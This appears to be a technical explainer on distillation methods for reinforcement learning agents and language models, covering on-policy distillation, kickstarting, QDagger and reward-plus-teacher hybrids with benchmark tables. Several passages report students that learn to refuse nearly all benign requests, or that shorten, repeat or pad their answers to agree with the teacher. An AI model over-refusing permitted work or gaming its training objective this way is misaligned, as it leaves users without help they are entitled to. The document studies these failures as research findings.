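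The average reward is $-2 + q - p + 2pq$. Each probability is a sigmoid function of its own parameter, so its derivative with respect to that parameter is $p(1-p)$ or $q(1-q)$. The reward alone therefore changes the two parameters at rates $p(1-p)(2q-1)$ and $q(1-q)(1+2p)$. The student reaches the teacher's state with probability $p$, so the matching loss subtracts $4p\,q(1-q)$ from the second rate. Together:

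$$\dot x = p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \dot y = q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

The student starts at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.7$. Going right first is better as long as the student usually goes left afterwards, so $p$ rises. As it does, the student encounters the teacher's guidance more often, and $q$ falls. When $p$ reaches 0.7, $q$ has fallen to 0.5, and going right first is no longer better. Both probabilities then fall until $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.3. Once $p$ drops below 0.5, the reward outweighs the teacher's guidance, so $q$ rises and the student eventually returns to its starting point. The quantity $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}+\frac{1}{q(1-q)}$ stays constant throughout, which keeps the student on a closed loop around $p=q=\tfrac12$.

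The missing term breaks the loop. The average matching loss is $p(4q-4)$, and its derivative with respect to the first parameter is $p(1-p)(4q-4)$. Subtracting this from the first rate gives

$$\dot x = p(1-p)(3-2q),$$

which is always positive. The student learns to go right first, and once $p$ is above one half, $q$ falls towards zero. It ends up going right twice, for a reward of −3, the worst in the game. This is still the maximum of the combined objective, reward minus matching loss, which is +1 for this policy and at most 0 for the other three pairs of moves. The repair makes learning settle, but it can't make the objective a good one.

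The outcome also depends on a constant in the matching loss that has no effect on the usual update. Replacing $4q-4$ with $4q$ leaves the original loop unchanged, but the repaired first rate becomes $-p(1-p)(1+2q)$, which is always negative, and the student learns to go left twice. The original loss rewards the student for visiting the state where it can agree with the teacher. The shifted loss penalises disagreement there without rewarding agreement, so the student avoids that state.

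Czarnecki and colleagues leave open how these methods behave with neural networks on large tasks. They note that researchers often force training to settle by shrinking the learning rate or stopping early, which may hide this kind of cycling.

### Two repaired methods

N-distill is the general form of this repair. It keeps the usual matching loss and adds a penalty equal to the loss in the next state. The penalty uses the next state because an action can't change the current one. With this penalty, the update is the gradient of the total mismatch along the student's own episodes.

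The choice between cross-entropy and KL divergence matters for N-distill, although the two losses are interchangeable in the usual update. They differ by the teacher's entropy, which is fixed for each state but depends on which states the student visits. In a state where the teacher gives four actions equal probability, even a perfect copy has a cross-entropy of 1.39 nats, while its KL divergence is zero. Minimising total cross-entropy therefore encourages the student to avoid states where the teacher's entropy is high.

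Expected entropy regularised distillation instead trains the student to produce whole episodes that are probable under the teacher's policy, by minimising the average of $\sum_t -\log\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)$. The older entropy regularised method has the same objective but optimises it entirely through rewards. After each action, the student receives the teacher's log-probability for that action as a reward, and learns nothing about the actions it didn't try. The expected version computes the current step's term exactly, by summing over all actions, and uses sampled rewards only for later steps.

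The difference appears when there are many actions. Czarnecki and colleagues used random grid worlds with four movement actions and added actions that did nothing, up to a total of about 4,000. A student that picks uniformly at random among 4,000 actions moves only about once in a thousand steps, so it rarely gets feedback on a useful action. Learning through rewards alone slowed drastically as they added actions, but ordinary on-policy distillation and the expected version still worked well.

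Czarnecki and colleagues recommend the expected version as the most reliable method. However, this test mainly shows the benefit of computing the current step exactly, since ordinary distillation also does that and did about as well without a long-run term. The expected version's cross-entropy loss, unlike reverse KL, also favours a deterministic student.

### The same choice in language models

For language models, the natural long-run objective is the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole responses. Let $r_t = \log\pi_T(x_t) - \log\pi_S(x_t)$ be the score of token $x_t$, as in the procedure from Thinking Machines. The objective is the average of the summed scores with the sign reversed. As Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show, its exact gradient multiplies each token's update by that token's score plus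 the scores of all the tokens after it. They also consider a family of updates that weight each token by

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Setting the discount $\gamma$ to 1 gives the exact gradient, and setting it to 0 gives the usual update. Thinking Machines uses 0 for simplicity. It calls higher values "more mathematically correct" but found that they didn't improve performance. *ADWIN* (2026) points out that a zero discount also makes it possible to train on unfinished responses.

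Matching one token at a time also lets developers use forward KL on student-written text. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), this combination isn't part of the gradient of a standard divergence between whole responses, because forward KL between whole responses averages over the teacher's responses, not the student's. It can still work better than reverse KL. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), Strauss, Fowl and Razin taught a 1.5-billion-parameter student to use programming interfaces that came out after the student was released. On prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the right name a probability of at most 0.1%, a student trained with forward KL, or an equal mix of forward and reverse, soon named the right interface as often as the teacher did. With reverse KL it learned much more slowly. They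 also prove that exact matching of whole responses has the same weakness as token-by-token reverse KL.

### How later mismatch changes earlier choices

Strauss and colleagues also work out what the long-run term does to a single token choice. In any given state, the exact update is the same as token-by-token reverse KL towards an altered teacher:

$$\tilde\pi_T(v) \;\propto\; \pi_T(v)\, e^{-D(v)},$$

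where $D(v)$ is the reverse KL over the rest of the response if the student picks token $v$. Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and the later mismatch is 5 after A but only 1 after B. The altered teacher gives B a probability of 0.86. The student learns to prefer a token that its teacher would usually avoid, because it imitates the teacher better afterwards.

This bias eventually disappears if the student can match the teacher everywhere, but that can take a very long time. Strauss and colleagues analyse a student that must go left at every fork of a tree. The teacher nearly always goes left, but after a wrong first move it picks at random because the goal is out of reach. An untrained student also picks at random, so it already matches the teacher perfectly after a wrong first move. For a tree of 15 levels and a teacher that errs once in 10,000 forks,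 the later mismatch is about 55 after a correct first move and zero after a wrong one.

In the theoretical version of this task, where the teacher's error rate shrinks as the tree gets deeper, a single exact update moves nearly all of the student's probability to the wrong first move. The number of updates the student needs to recover grows exponentially with the square of the number of levels, $L$. Token-by-token matching needs only on the order of $L\log L$ updates. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise causes neither the mistake nor the slow recovery. A small transformer trained on the 15-level tree made the same early mistake and corrected it only after it matched the teacher at later forks.

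The bias also appeared when Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. The student refused nearly all of them when it trained on whole-response reverse KL, while token-by-token matching moved it towards the teacher's rate. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they leave little room for the student and teacher to disagree, whereas a helpful answer can continue in many ways. Over-refusal also occurred with a pair of Gemma models.

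This may explain an older problem with MiniLLM, an early method for language models. As Song and Zheng describe it, MiniLLM computes the immediate term over all tokens and estimates the rest from samples, like expected entropy regularised distillation. Without two of its safeguards, mixing the teacher into the sampling and correcting for length, the student's reverse KL still fell, but its responses became repetitive, short or meaningless. A response that ends early has no more tokens on which the student and teacher can differ, and both models tend to continue a repetition in the same way.

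The same preference helps when a task has several good solutions and the student can already follow the teacher through one of them. Whole-response matching quickly makes the student more likely to start that solution, whereas token-by-token matching pushes it towards the solution the teacher prefers, which may be harder to learn. Strauss and colleagues confirmed this in a modified tree and an arithmetic task.

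When several teachers guide the same response, token-by-token matching and whole-response matching can have different solutions, even for a student with unlimited capacity. Di and colleagues derive the best policy for a student minimising a weighted average of its reverse KL from each teacher. This policy gives extra weight to tokens whose continuations the teachers agree on. Suppose two equally weighted teachers each choose evenly between tokens A and B. They agree completely on what follows A, but after B, one picks X 90% of the time and Y 10%, while the other does the reverse. Token-by-token matching gives A a probability of 50%, while whole-response matching gives it 62.5%. The multi-teacher systems that send each prompt to a single specialist avoid this difference.

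### Does restoring the long-run term help?

The usual argument against the exact update is that its gradient is noisy. In a response of $n$ tokens, it multiplies each token's gradient by a sum of up to $n$ scores. Fu and colleagues show that the worst-case bound on the variance then grows as $n^4$, compared with $n^2$ for the usual update. When they tested discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 in a small synthetic environment, higher values generally made the gradient noisier, and with a value of 1 the student did not move consistently towards its target. Scores from late in a response may also be poor guidance, because a teacher often becomes less reliable as the student's text gets longer.

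A discount between 0 and 1 is a compromise. Song and Zheng report that, with the γOPD method, an undiscounted sum produced very large gradients and made the student's output lose variety quickly, while an intermediate discount worked better. *β-OPSD* (2026) also uses a discount below 1, to limit the size of the sums on long responses.

*GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. It gives every token in a response the same credit, a weighted average of the response's token scores in which each token counts 1% less than the one before. The student writes several responses to each prompt, and the method subtracts all or most of their average credit and divides by the standard deviation, so a response earns credit mainly for doing better than the others. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for students with 1.7 billion parameters. "Thinking"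 teachers write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Teacher | Student | Usual update | GR-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base model | Base model | 23.3% | 27.8% |
| 4B, not thinking | Instruction-trained | 34.1% | 45.1% |
| 32B, not thinking | Instruction-trained | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| 4B, thinking | Base model | 8.4% | 29.6% |
| 32B, thinking | Base model | 10.1% | 24.5% |

With the thinking teachers, the usual update made training collapse, which accounts for the very low scores. But sequence credit could also fail. When Wang and colleagues trained directly on the weighted average, without comparing responses, all five pairs failed, with the students' responses growing towards the length limit as their rewards fell. Removing the discount caused a similar decline even with the comparison in place. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student may learn to pad its answers with repetitive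 text that the teacher can easily predict.

These gains are weak evidence for the long-run term. With weights that shrink by 1% per token, the first 100 tokens carry 63% of the total weight and the first 500 carry over 99%, in responses of up to 28,672 tokens. A token at position 1,000 therefore gets credit almost entirely for earlier text, which it couldn't have affected. The exact gradient counts only the token's own score and later ones. The usual update in this comparison also lacked the normalisation between responses, which could account for much of the improvement. A fairer test would apply the same normalisation to both updates and change only how much later scores count. Until someone runs that test, immediate matching is the safer default for long responses, particularly when the student could improve its agreement with the teacher by stopping early, refusing or repeating itself.

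## What happens when the teacher's guidance is mixed with reward?

Kickstarting adds reward to distillation, which lets the student correct its teacher's mistakes. Schmitt and colleagues train the student to minimise

$$\ell_{\mathrm{kick}} = \ell_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T,\pi_S).$$

The first term is an ordinary actor-critic loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the teacher's action probabilities and the student's, in states the student itself reached. The distillation weight $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly the second term is weighted after $k$ updates. It starts high, because the teacher gives feedback at every step while rewards may be rare, and falls to zero so that the student eventually learns from reward alone.

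Schmitt and colleagues compare the teacher term to the entropy bonus in actor-critic training. The entropy bonus pulls the policy towards random play, but only as a default until the agent learns from rewards what works. The teacher term instead pulls the policy towards the teacher's, which is a better default because the teacher is already trained.

### When to let go of the teacher

The main tests used DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. A score of 100 on a task means human-level play, higher scores count as 100, and the overall score is the average across tasks. The teacher, a small network with two convolutional (image-processing) layers, had reached an overall score of 39.7 after 10 billion frames of play. The student had 15 convolutional layers.

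The table shows how the student performed with different weights. The second column is a rough measure of total teaching, calculated by multiplying the average weight by the number of frames, in billions, over which it applied.

| Distillation weight | Total teaching | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
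| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant at 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Tuned automatically | Varies | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After a billion frames, every student with a teacher had roughly the teacher's final score, whatever the schedule. By 10 billion frames, the choice of schedule made a difference of 20 points. A constant teaching weight of 1 left the student at 41.2, barely above its teacher and more than 10 points below the same network trained without one. The student with the slowest fade also finished below the network trained without a teacher, even though it trained on reward alone for the last 6 billion frames. The final score depended mainly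 on the total amount of teaching, whether it came from a high weight or a long fade. One likely reason the harm lasts is that a policy that closely follows the teacher rarely tries other actions, so it collects little evidence that they would earn more reward.

The automatic schedule came from population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Periodically, each agent compares its score with another's and copies that agent's network and settings if the other is clearly ahead. The method also makes small random changes to the settings, including the distillation weight, to try new values. It cut the weight to almost nothing after 2 billion frames without anyone choosing a schedule, but it finished 3.9 points behind the best schedule. This may be because it selects agents by their current score, and good and bad schedules still scored about the same after a billion frames.

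The student's advantage also shrank as training went on. With automatic tuning, the network without a teacher needed 6.9 times as many frames as the student to reach a score of 30, but only 1.5 times as many to reach 50. Neither ratio includes the 10 billion frames that the teacher had played. Kickstarting therefore reduces total training only when a teacher already exists or when one teacher is used for many students, as in a search for a better architecture.

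### Learning from several specialists

Schmitt and colleagues also gave the student a specialist teacher for each task, each with its own distillation weight. The student reached a score of 50 after 0.85 billion frames and finished at 73.8. The network without teachers needed 9.58 times as many frames to reach 50. The student also did much better than one trained on the specialists' guidance without reward, and the gap widened as training went on.

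In a laser-tag game with three opponents, rewards were frequent and the specialist teacher learned to play well. With only one opponent, rewards were so rare that the specialist for that version learned nothing. The student still mastered both versions, because automatic tuning quickly cut the incompetent specialist's weight to zero and what the student had learned from the other specialist carried over. On average, however, a single fading weight shared by all the specialists did almost as well as separate ones.

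Guidance on actions can also teach a skill that isn't visible in any one action, such as memory. In one navigation task, the agent had to find the same goal repeatedly in a random maze, starting from a new place each time. The kickstarted student learned to remember the layout, but the network without a teacher never did. The specialist teacher gave the student only action probabilities, but the student had to remember the maze to predict them after a restart.

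### Why students that learn values are harder to wean

The reward and teacher terms can conflict, as they did in the two-move game where the student circled forever. An actor-critic student is partly protected because the teacher term trains only its policy, not its value estimates. A Q-learning student derives its policy from its Q-values, so both losses change those values.

Suppose that entering a certain room adds 5 to the teacher's return, because the teacher can collect what is inside. A student that can't do this yet gains nothing by entering. The teacher term pushes the gap between the student's Q-values for entering and for walking past toward 5, while the student's own experience pushes it toward zero. The estimates settle in between, and the errors spread because Q-learning uses each state's estimates as targets for the states before it. When the teacher term fades, the estimates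 shift and the ranking of actions can change.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that an inconsistency of this kind explains the collapses they saw on ten Atari games. Their teachers were DQN agents that had played for 400 million frames. The students were also DQN agents, but they played for only 10 million frames and lost their teacher after 6 million. Until then, the distillation weight was proportional to

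$$\max\left(1 - \frac{G_S}{G_T},\, 0\right),$$

where $G_S$ and $G_T$ are the student's and teacher's average returns. A student earning 60% of the teacher's return had 40% of the initial weight, and one that caught up had none.

Their own method, QDagger, has two stages. The student first trains on a million moves from the teacher's record, and then on its own play. In both stages it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TD}} - \lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\log\pi_S(a\mid s)\right],$$

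where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TD}}$ is the Q-learning loss. (The formula in the paper omits the minus sign, which would train the student to avoid the teacher's actions.) The first stage brings the student close to the teacher's usual states, and the second corrects it in the states where it actually ends up, as in DAgger.

Agarwal and colleagues compared QDagger with five other methods, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. A student without a teacher scored about 0.39.

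| Method | What the teacher supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Recorded moves, mixed with the student's own | Slightly better than no teacher |
| Jump-start | The opening moves of each episode | No gain, and worse with long openings |
| Offline pretraining | Recorded moves, before the student plays | About half the teacher's score, with little gain afterwards |
| DQfD | Recorded moves, then its best action in the student's states | Severe collapse on weaning |
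| Kickstarting | Action probabilities in the student's states | Drop on weaning; never passed the teacher |
| QDagger | Recorded moves, then action probabilities in the student's states | Beat the teacher in 75% of runs |

Kickstarting is QDagger without the pretraining stage, and DQfD replaces the teacher's probabilities with a penalty for ranking another action above the teacher's best. The comparison suggests that both the pretraining and the full probabilities matter, although QDagger also had a million more updates than kickstarting. QDagger, kickstarting and offline pretraining ranked in the same order with a different teacher.

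The collapses were worst when the Q-learning target used only one real reward before relying on the student's estimate for the next state. With three real rewards, students recovered quickly. Using many more slowed learning, so the number of rewards needs tuning before poor results can be attributed to the teacher.

Other evidence on fading out the teacher's guidance agrees with the DMLab-30 results. When Agarwal and colleagues moved a DQN policy into a larger, more modern agent, pure imitation only matched the teacher. Adding reward while keeping the teacher's weight fixed did better but soon levelled off. When the teacher's weight was reduced over training, the student kept improving. But a head start from a teacher doesn't always lead to a better final policy. On a simulated humanoid running task, the taught student led for 10 million steps and then finished level with one that learned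 alone.

### Is the teacher mainly preventing forgetting?

A student with the same architecture as its teacher can start from a copy of the teacher's weights. In a simulator for steering high-altitude balloons, Agarwal and colleagues found that the original network, when trained further, outperformed every student they trained with QDagger. But when an agent starts from a skilled policy, training on reward can destroy its skills before it gets to use them.

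*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied this in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The starting network scored just over 5,000 points after learning to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded steps. Further training on reward alone made it worse. When training also included a kickstarting term, with the original network as the teacher, the network scored over 10,000, twice the previous record for a neural network.

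In this experiment, the teacher had no skills that the student lacked at the start, so the benefit must have come from keeping old skills. The original network rarely got past the first level, so early training consisted mostly of first-level states. Training on those states damaged the network's play on deeper levels because play on all levels relied on the same parameters. The agent then had to relearn the deeper levels when it reached them.

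Kickstarting protects a skill only in states that the student visits. NetHack includes a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward. The kickstarted agent struggled to keep its ability to solve the puzzle because it seldom got that far early in training. An alternative, which Wołczyk and colleagues call behavioural cloning, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a stored set of states. It scored lower than kickstarting overall, but its training included the puzzle throughout.

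Kickstarting failed completely when the teacher could do only the later part of a task. In one experiment, a robot arm had to hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, and the teacher could do only the last two. During the first two stages, kickstarting pushed the student to imitate a teacher that had never learned them. Behavioural cloning left the student free to learn those stages while preserving its ability to do the last two, and the robot completed all four in 80% of attempts. The same problem ruled out kickstarting in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the teacher had trained only from the seventh room onwards.

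An untrained critic can also harm a skilled policy by producing misleading advantage estimates. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found that pretraining the critic along with the policy reduced forgetting in some environments.

Language models forget in a similar way. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and the original, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets, whatever the training method. A model can also lose skills on the task it is practising. When reward training compares several responses to the same prompt, the model learns nothing from that prompt if the responses are all right or all wrong. Problems it has mastered therefore stop contributing to training, and the skill can fade.

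Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect. They saved the successful responses from reward-training runs, then trained fresh copies of the starting models on them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. In one of them, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 23.2% of mathematics problems after training in the original order and 26.0% after shuffled training. The share it solved at least once in 64 attempts was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with shuffling. Replaying earlier successes during the ordered training raised the 51.9% by 7.2 points. Replay also reduced forgetting in real reward training, so a model's own past successes can partly replace a teacher in helping it retain what it could already do.

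Kickstarting does more than prevent forgetting. The DMLab-30 students started from random weights and had no skills to lose, yet they learned much faster with a teacher. The teacher term speeds up learning in a new network and mainly preserves skills in a pretrained one. If the term fades at a rate that suits a new network, it may fade too quickly for a pretrained agent that hasn't yet reached the states where it needs its old skills.

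### Adding the two losses in language models

Most recent language-model experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the reward part. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, but a teacher can add information about individual tokens. Three methods combine the reward and teacher signals in different ways.

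*KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines the teacher's guidance with reward most directly, by adding a reverse KL loss to GRPO. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Distilled RL, which uses the teacher to decide which tokens of a good response deserve the most credit. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) presents advantage-based on-policy distillation (AOPD), which weights the teacher's tokens by how much they help the student succeed.

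All three studies tried adding the two losses together. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, which differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable. "Teacher only" means on-policy distillation.

| Study and student | Start | Reward only | Teacher only | Losses added | Study's own alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 1.5B | 51.4 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 | – |
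| Xu and colleagues, 3B | 21.3 | 31.3 | 30.8 | 32.5 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 4B | 46.3 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.7B | 39.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B | 31.7 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues, 1.7B | 29.3 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 | 48.6 |

Adding the losses together improved on the better single signal by 1.1 to 1.2 points in Xu and colleagues' study, and by at most 0.1 in the other two. The methods' inventors ran these comparisons, and they had more reason to tune their own methods than the rival ones. The balance between the losses may also matter. KDRL's score in the last row is much closer to reward alone than to distillation alone, which would be expected if the teacher's weight was too low for that task. According to *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026), gains can also be small because one score per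 response adds little to a signal that already covers every token.

For the results in the table, Xu and colleagues lowered the weight on the teacher's guidance from 0.005 to 0.001 over the first 80 of 280 steps, then kept it there. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, this beat a constant weight of 0.002 by only 0.4 points, a far smaller effect than on DMLab-30. But this student had a much stronger teacher, which averaged 72.5, and never came close to surpassing it.

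How the teacher's scores entered the update mattered more. When Xu and colleagues added the teacher's token scores to a response's reward, training collapsed early. Doing this combines the scores into one number for the whole response, which loses the token-level detail that makes distillation useful. Training was stable when the teacher's scores had a separate loss. KDRL also beat distillation alone and GRPO alone when each trained for about 80 hours, enough for 280 steps of KDRL, 200 of distillation or 460 of GRPO.

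### Using the teacher only where the reward agrees

When a student solves a problem in its own way, the teacher loss still penalises tokens the teacher would have avoided. Xu and colleagues applied that loss only to wrong answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, and responses became over 10% shorter. Restricting the loss further, to prompts on which every response failed, gave little improvement over reward alone, probably because it discarded too much guidance.

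Conversely, Distilled RL uses the teacher only on responses with a positive advantage. It multiplies each token's reward update by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Because the student wrote the text, most ratios tend to be below 1, so Wang and colleagues divide them by their geometric mean over the response. For example, ratios of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 become weights of 2.52, 0.63 and 0.63. The response keeps its credit, but more of it goes to the token the teacher favours.

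The two rules don't contradict each other, because KDRL adds the teacher's signal while Distilled RL multiplies by it. In a wrong response, the reward update makes every token less probable. Multiplying that update by the teacher's ratio would give the largest penalty to the tokens the teacher favours most. When Wang and colleagues tried this multiplication, average accuracy fell by 8.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter student and 6.4 for the 1.5-billion one. Leaving out the division by the geometric mean lowered it by only 1.2 to 1.5 points.

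Wang and colleagues found that the share of prompts with no correct response fell faster under Distilled RL than under reward alone or distillation alone. This suggests that what the student learned on solved problems carried over to others, which matters because one objection to the method is that the teacher can't help with a problem the student never solves. The largest gain over distillation, 4.7 points, came when the student and teacher were from different model families, where plain imitation is least reliable. The simple mixture in this study weighted the losses about equally and apparently kept those weights fixed, so it's unclear how much of Distilled RL's lead would remain against a mixture with a well-chosen schedule.

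Other methods drop whole responses. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps a correct response only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong one only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) applies nearly the same test to the average token score. That score averages below zero on the student's own text, so many correct responses will fail the test and most wrong ones will pass. This makes the filter similar to KDRL's rule of correcting only failures. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) decides for each prompt whether the student should learn from the teacher or from reward alone.

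### Does the teacher's choice help this student?

A token can be a good choice for the teacher but a bad one for the student if it begins a solution that only the teacher can finish. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this with 512 responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter student. In each response, they found the position where the two models disagreed most, substituted the teacher's most likely token, and let the student write the rest. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some of these reversals would probably follow any change of wording, and the researchers report no control with a neutral replacement. Even so, there is no sign that using the teacher's token where the models disagreed most helped on balance.

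AOPD therefore changes what the student learns from each suggestion. Ordinary forward KL training maximises $\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\log\pi_S(a\mid s)$, which makes every token the teacher uses more probable. AOPD maximises

$$\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,A_S(s,a)\,\log\pi_S(a\mid s),$$

where $A_S(s,a)$ is the token's advantage under the student's own policy. A token that hurts the student becomes less probable even if the teacher favours it.

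Measuring $A_S$ directly would take new responses from every position. Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid this by estimating the whole objective from responses that the student has already written. For a token $x_t$ in a response whose reward is $\tilde R$ above the average of the others, the estimate is

$$\tilde R\left[\frac{\pi_T(x_t)}{\pi_S(x_t)}\log\pi_S(x_t) - \sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\pi_S(a)\right].$$

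If the response succeeded, training reinforces the student's token, especially if the teacher also favours it, and makes the teacher's alternatives less probable. If the response failed, the student's token becomes less probable and the alternatives more probable. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because one final result is used to estimate the value of thousands of tokens. AOPD caps the ratio at 4 to stop rare tokens from dominating.

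On mathematics, AOPD averaged 2.8 points more than forward KL distillation. On coding, AOPD scored 74.4% on HumanEval, against 71.8% for GRPO, but distillation did slightly better than AOPD on MultiPL-E, which tests several programming languages.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also prove that adding reward to imitation doesn't guarantee improvement. For any fixed balance between reward and forward KL, there is a two-step task in which the teacher is better than the student but a small update makes the student worse. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that a small step towards the teacher always reduces the mismatch between them, but its effect on reward depends on whether the student can succeed after the tokens the teacher favours.

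Moving a student towards a better teacher can lower the student's success rate. Suppose a problem has an easy method, which works half the time for anyone, and a hard one. The student tries the hard method 10% of the time and always fails, so it succeeds on 45% of attempts overall. The teacher uses the hard method 90% of the time and always completes it, so it succeeds on 95%. If each of the student's probabilities moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, the student tries the hard method 18% of the time but completes it in only one try out of ten, and its overall success rate falls to 42.8%. If reward and the teacher's guidance were weighted equally, the reward term would offset less than a tenth of the fall for a small step.

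But this loss is temporary. If each further step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the student's success rate is above 45% after five steps and eventually approaches 95%. AOPD would start by making the hard method less probable, because trying it lowers the student's current chance of success. The student might then abandon the method before learning to complete it, in which case its success rate could never exceed 50%. Weighting by the student's advantage therefore suits a teacher whose methods the student can already partly carry out. If the method is new to the student, plain imitation that is later faded out may be worth the early losses.

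## Does a better teacher make a better student?

In games, a better teacher usually makes a better student. On DMLab-30, Schmitt and colleagues found that larger teachers produced better kickstarted students. Agarwal and colleagues trained the same Atari student with several DQN teachers, and it scored higher with a teacher that had played for 400 million frames than with one that had played for 20 million. Spigler likewise found that damaged teachers produced worse students than intact ones.

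Agarwal and colleagues also trained an older DQN agent for another 20 million frames with a different optimiser, which raised its score to that of the 400-million-frame teacher. The same student got different results depending on which of the two agents taught it. Two different policies can earn the same return, and one may be easier for a student to copy or improve on.

Strong teachers may also work better in games, because a student that starts with random weights has no useful policy to preserve and is about equally far from every teacher. A language-model student usually starts with a working policy, and in on-policy distillation the teacher has to score text in the student's style. In 2026 several groups varied the teacher while keeping the student and training settings fixed, and the stronger teacher often produced the worse student.

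### Stronger teachers that taught nothing

Li and colleagues compared two teachers for the same student, R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the written answers of its large reasoning model, R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the student model after further reinforcement learning. The other, R1-Distill-7B, was a larger model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way as the student, and it was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL when trained with JustRL as its teacher, but didn't improve at all with the 7B model.

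*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with the same three models. The student's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with JustRL as the teacher, but only to 30.2% with R1-Distill-7B, even though the 7B model itself scored 46.6%. In the *GR-OPD* experiments, an instruction-trained student also scored lower with a 32-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one, with either kind of update.

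Li and colleagues then used JustRL as the student. When the teacher was R1-Distill-1.5B, the model JustRL was trained from, JustRL lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, as expected when a student imitates a weaker model. But when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which was slightly better than its student, JustRL still fell to the same level along almost the same curve.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the two R1-Distill models give similar probabilities to the next token in the student's text because they learned from the same data by the same method. On this view, the larger model scores higher because it fits that data better, but the student doesn't gain that advantage by learning from its token probabilities. A small student can copy how a larger model writes without acquiring the skill that makes the larger model's solutions succeed.

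Similarity to the student also mattered when two teachers had comparable ability. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. Both teachers had 4 billion parameters. One was Qwen's finished model, and Li and colleagues made the other by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 4B base model. Their version scored slightly lower but produced the better student. Its most likely tokens also overlapped more with the student's at the start of training. The finished model reached the same level of overlap later in training, but its student remained less accurate.

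### A coding student and its future self

Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, reports a sharper reversal in programming. The student was a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. The test had 172 hard algorithmic problems, each requiring the model to write a complete C++ program without running it. Programs were scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit, and scores were averaged over five attempts per problem.

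Ma first trained a copy of the student with reinforcement learning for 124 updates, mostly on rewards from running the programs it wrote. This copy, the student's "future self", was one of three teachers. The other two were much stronger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash. Each teacher then taught a fresh copy of the original student for ten updates. Ma later ran a similar comparison in mathematics with publicly available models. In that comparison, the future self was DeepScaleR, a reward-trained version of R1-Distill-1.5B.

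| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 9B | Future self | 14.65 | 7.10 | 13.55 |
| Code, 9B | Qwen3.8-27B | 30.42 | 7.10 | 3.68 |
| Code, 9B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 34.99 | 7.10 | 3.24 |
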